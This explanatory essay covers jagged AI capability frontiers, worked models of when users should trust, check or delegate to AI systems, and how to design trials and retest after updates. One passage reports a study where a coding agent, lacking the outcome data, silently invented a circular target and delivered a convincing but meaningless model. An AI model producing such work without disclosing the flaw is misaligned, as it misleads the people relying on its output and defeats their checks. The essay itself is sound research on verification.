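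Anthis and colleagues suggest separating a frontier's alignment, which is whether it runs where people expect, from its clarity, which is how sure people are of where it runs. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, for example, but everyone knows what it can do. In the diagram experiment, both patterns of error were about equally easy to notice, which may be why people didn't mind the stranger one. The researchers have not yet tested what happens when one pattern is harder to learn than another.

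### Why users meet the widest gaps

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans works out when a user who can't see a system's weak spots should use it at all. He models the tasks the system has learned as points along a line. Neighbouring tasks have similar answers, but the answers drift apart at random as the distance between tasks grows. The system estimates the answer to a task between two known points by drawing a straight line between the answers at those points.

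If the task is a distance a from one known point and b from the other, the expected squared error is ab / (a + b). The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 8, it is 0.875 one unit from either end and rises to 2 in the middle. The average over a gap of length X is X/6.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. Someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average length of the span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. This is the inspection paradox, in which a random position is more likely to fall in a long span because long spans take up more room.

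A benchmark with one question from each gap would therefore understate the average error for a user whose tasks are spread evenly along the line. The benchmark would give 5/6, or 0.83, while the user would face 6.8/6, or 1.13.

Suppose using the system is worth 1 minus error/q and not using it is worth 0. The value q is the amount of error that cancels out the benefit, so it is small when mistakes are serious. A user who can't see the gaps should adopt the system only if its average error is no more than q.

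If the known points are scattered completely at random, with λ of them per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average gap around a random task is twice as long, 2/λ. Dividing by 6 gives an average error of 1/(3λ), so blind adoption is worthwhile when q ≥ 1/(3λ).

The bridge shows how much the user would gain from seeing the gaps. With q = 1, the benchmark's figure implies a gain of 0.17 per task from using the system for everything, but the user actually loses 0.13 per task.

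| What the user can see | Share of tasks given to the system | Average value over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and uses the system for everything | 100% | −0.13 |
| Nothing, and avoids the system | 0% | 0 |
| Whether a task is in a short or a long gap | 20% | 0.13 |
| The expected error on each task | 43% | 0.24 |

In the last row, the user also gives the system tasks within 1.17 metres of a pylon on the long spans, where the error is still below 1. The system is the same in every row, so all of the gain comes from knowing when to use it.

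Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Blind use would then be worth 0.43, and no point on the bridge would be too risky for this user. But someone who could tolerate only half as much error would be in the same position as the first user was before the change. A general improvement can therefore make blind use sensible for ordinary work but still leave people with high stakes needing a map.

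The benefit of new knowledge also depends on where it is added. One extra pylon in the middle of the long span cuts the user's average error from 1.13 to 0.60, while one in the middle of the short span cuts it only to 1.10. A benchmark that weights every gap equally would show the same improvement in both cases, so a developer working towards that benchmark would have no particular reason to close the big gaps.

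The model depends on tasks being spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask for common tasks, and developers have covered those best, users will encounter the long gaps less often than the formula implies, though people with unusual work will encounter them more often. The error also rises smoothly towards the middle of each gap, so the model describes a jagged frontier rather than a capability cliff.

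### Why checking can stop suddenly

So far, the same person has done the checking and borne the losses from errors. In an organisation, the worker usually puts in the time and effort to check, while the employer bears most of the loss from a mistake. Suppose that in the first example the employer loses 10 from an error and the worker loses only 1. The worker then gains from checking only if the chance of an error is above 15%. The actual chance is 10%, so a worker who acts in their own interest checks nothing, and the employer gets −0.1 per task when it could have had 0.7.

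Behaviour changes abruptly at that threshold. A worker whose estimate of the error rate falls from 16% to 14% goes from checking everything to checking nothing. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find similar jumps in a more general model, in which workers choose how much to delegate to an AI system and how hard to check its output. Depending on their abilities, workers do best to do the task themselves, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check the output.

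In the paper's numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, so a worker who is very bad at spotting errors loses 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 by delegating, but avoids the effort of doing the task. If avoiding that effort is worth 1.39 to the worker, the worker does the task. If it is worth 1.41, the worker delegates all of it, and the success rate drops at once from 75% to 65%. The employer loses about 2.2 per task, even after counting the effort saved.

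The jump occurs because every additional bit of delegation is worth the same to the worker, so if delegating a little helps, delegating everything helps more. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows faster as workers delegate more, some workers delegate only part of the work and the transition becomes smoother. Even in the original example, the effort that delegating workers put into checking rises steadily from zero as they get better at finding errors.

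A better AI system can make results worse. Suppose an upgrade raises a system's success rate on a task from 65% to 70%, and a worker doing the same task succeeds 75% of the time. Before the upgrade, the worker did the task because a 10-point advantage was worth the effort. A 5-point advantage isn't, so the worker now delegates the task to the system. The employer sees quality fall suddenly after the upgrade, although the system has improved and has no capability cliff.

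In the model, paying workers for checks that the employer can observe leads more of them to check, while letting them overestimate the AI system leads more of them to delegate when they shouldn't. These predictions still need testing. Huang and colleagues applied their formulas to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, but only as an illustration. The clinician got 17 cases fully right alone and 15 with AI, a difference too small to mean much, and took about a third less time with AI.

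### Who is able to check

The first example assumed that a check finds every error. If it finds only half, checking everything is worth 0.15 instead of 0.7, and if it finds less than about 36%, the user would do better to avoid the system. A user who can see the edge can instead keep the risky tenth of tasks away from the system, which yields 0.9 without any checks.

Finding errors can be hard even for specialists. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a program that predicts which employees will leave, working with a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data didn't record who had left, as stated in the instructions.

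When asked to do the whole task at once, the agent invented a substitute for the missing information from some of the other data, then used the same data to predict it. The resulting accuracy of about 90% or more was meaningless. Eleven of the 15 trained models that participants submitted had this flaw.

The eight participants with the most relevant expertise averaged 51% on questions about their own finished work, compared with 22% for the others. Only two people recognised that their model was circular, and both were experts. But expertise helped only people who stayed involved. Three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

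Staying involved took time, and the participants who understood their work best had completed an average of 30% of what the task required, compared with 76% for the rest. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their work was no better. The sample was small and the time limit was tight, and Ma and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Even so, an employer who measures only how much work gets finished would reward the people least able to notice errors in it.

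### Choosing trial tasks

A trial before adoption can reveal an edge at much lower cost than live work, but a short trial is weak evidence that a system is reliable. At the prices in the first example, a user can safely skip checks only if the error rate is below 2.7%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 109 tasks in a row without a mistake. A system that is wrong 10% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 tasks without an error.

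Even a long trial shows only how a system performs on the kinds of work it includes. A consulting firm that had tried GPT-4 on the shoe tasks would have seen excellent results but learned nothing about how it would do on the brand task. Running a separate trial for each kind of work is therefore safer than averaging all the results together. Where that is too expensive, the bridge example suggests starting with the tasks least like anything already tried, where the widest gaps are likely to be. Gans also shows that people can learn a system's weak spots quickly in narrow, standardised work but only slowly in open-ended work, where experience with one task is little help in predicting performance on the next.

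Trial tasks should have answers the user already knows. The consultants' graders and the professionals with the coding agent could judge only the finished work, which looked convincing. Some tasks should also be easier than the planned work, since Bhatia's puzzle model failed only on boards that were nearly finished. Running each task several times would show whether a success was luck.

### Retesting after an update

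Updating a model can change the limits found in a trial. A negative flip is a question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines whether signals available when a model answers can identify these cases, and finds no universal one. The researchers made each model's answers reproducible, so the flips weren't random variation between tries.

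Suppose the system in the first example improves from 90% to 93% accuracy but now fails 3% of the tasks it used to get right. Out of 100 tasks, it fixes 5.7 of the 10 old errors and makes 2.7 new ones. A user who still checks only the tenth of tasks that used to be risky catches none of the new errors, and the average value falls from 0.97 to 0.67. The user would now do slightly better by checking everything. Bansal's inspector, who kept checking only shiny parts after an update, had the same problem.

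Users can also miss improvements. Someone who has learned not to give a system certain tasks gets no new evidence about how it handles them, so they may keep avoiding those tasks long after an update has made them safe to delegate. Gans derives this trap by assuming that updates never make a system worse at anything. That assumption can fail, as shown by negative flips, in which a new version gets wrong what the old one got right. A retest should therefore include both tasks the old version handled well and tasks it failed.

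Spot checks on live work are a weaker safeguard. If the user checks a random 5% of the supposedly safe results, that comes to 45 checks in the first 1,000 tasks after the update. Those checks have about a 75% chance of catching at least one of the 27 new errors, but nearly all of the others will already have gone out. Testing the new version on 45 similar tasks with known answers gives the same chance of exposing the problem before the user switches and anyone relies on the results.
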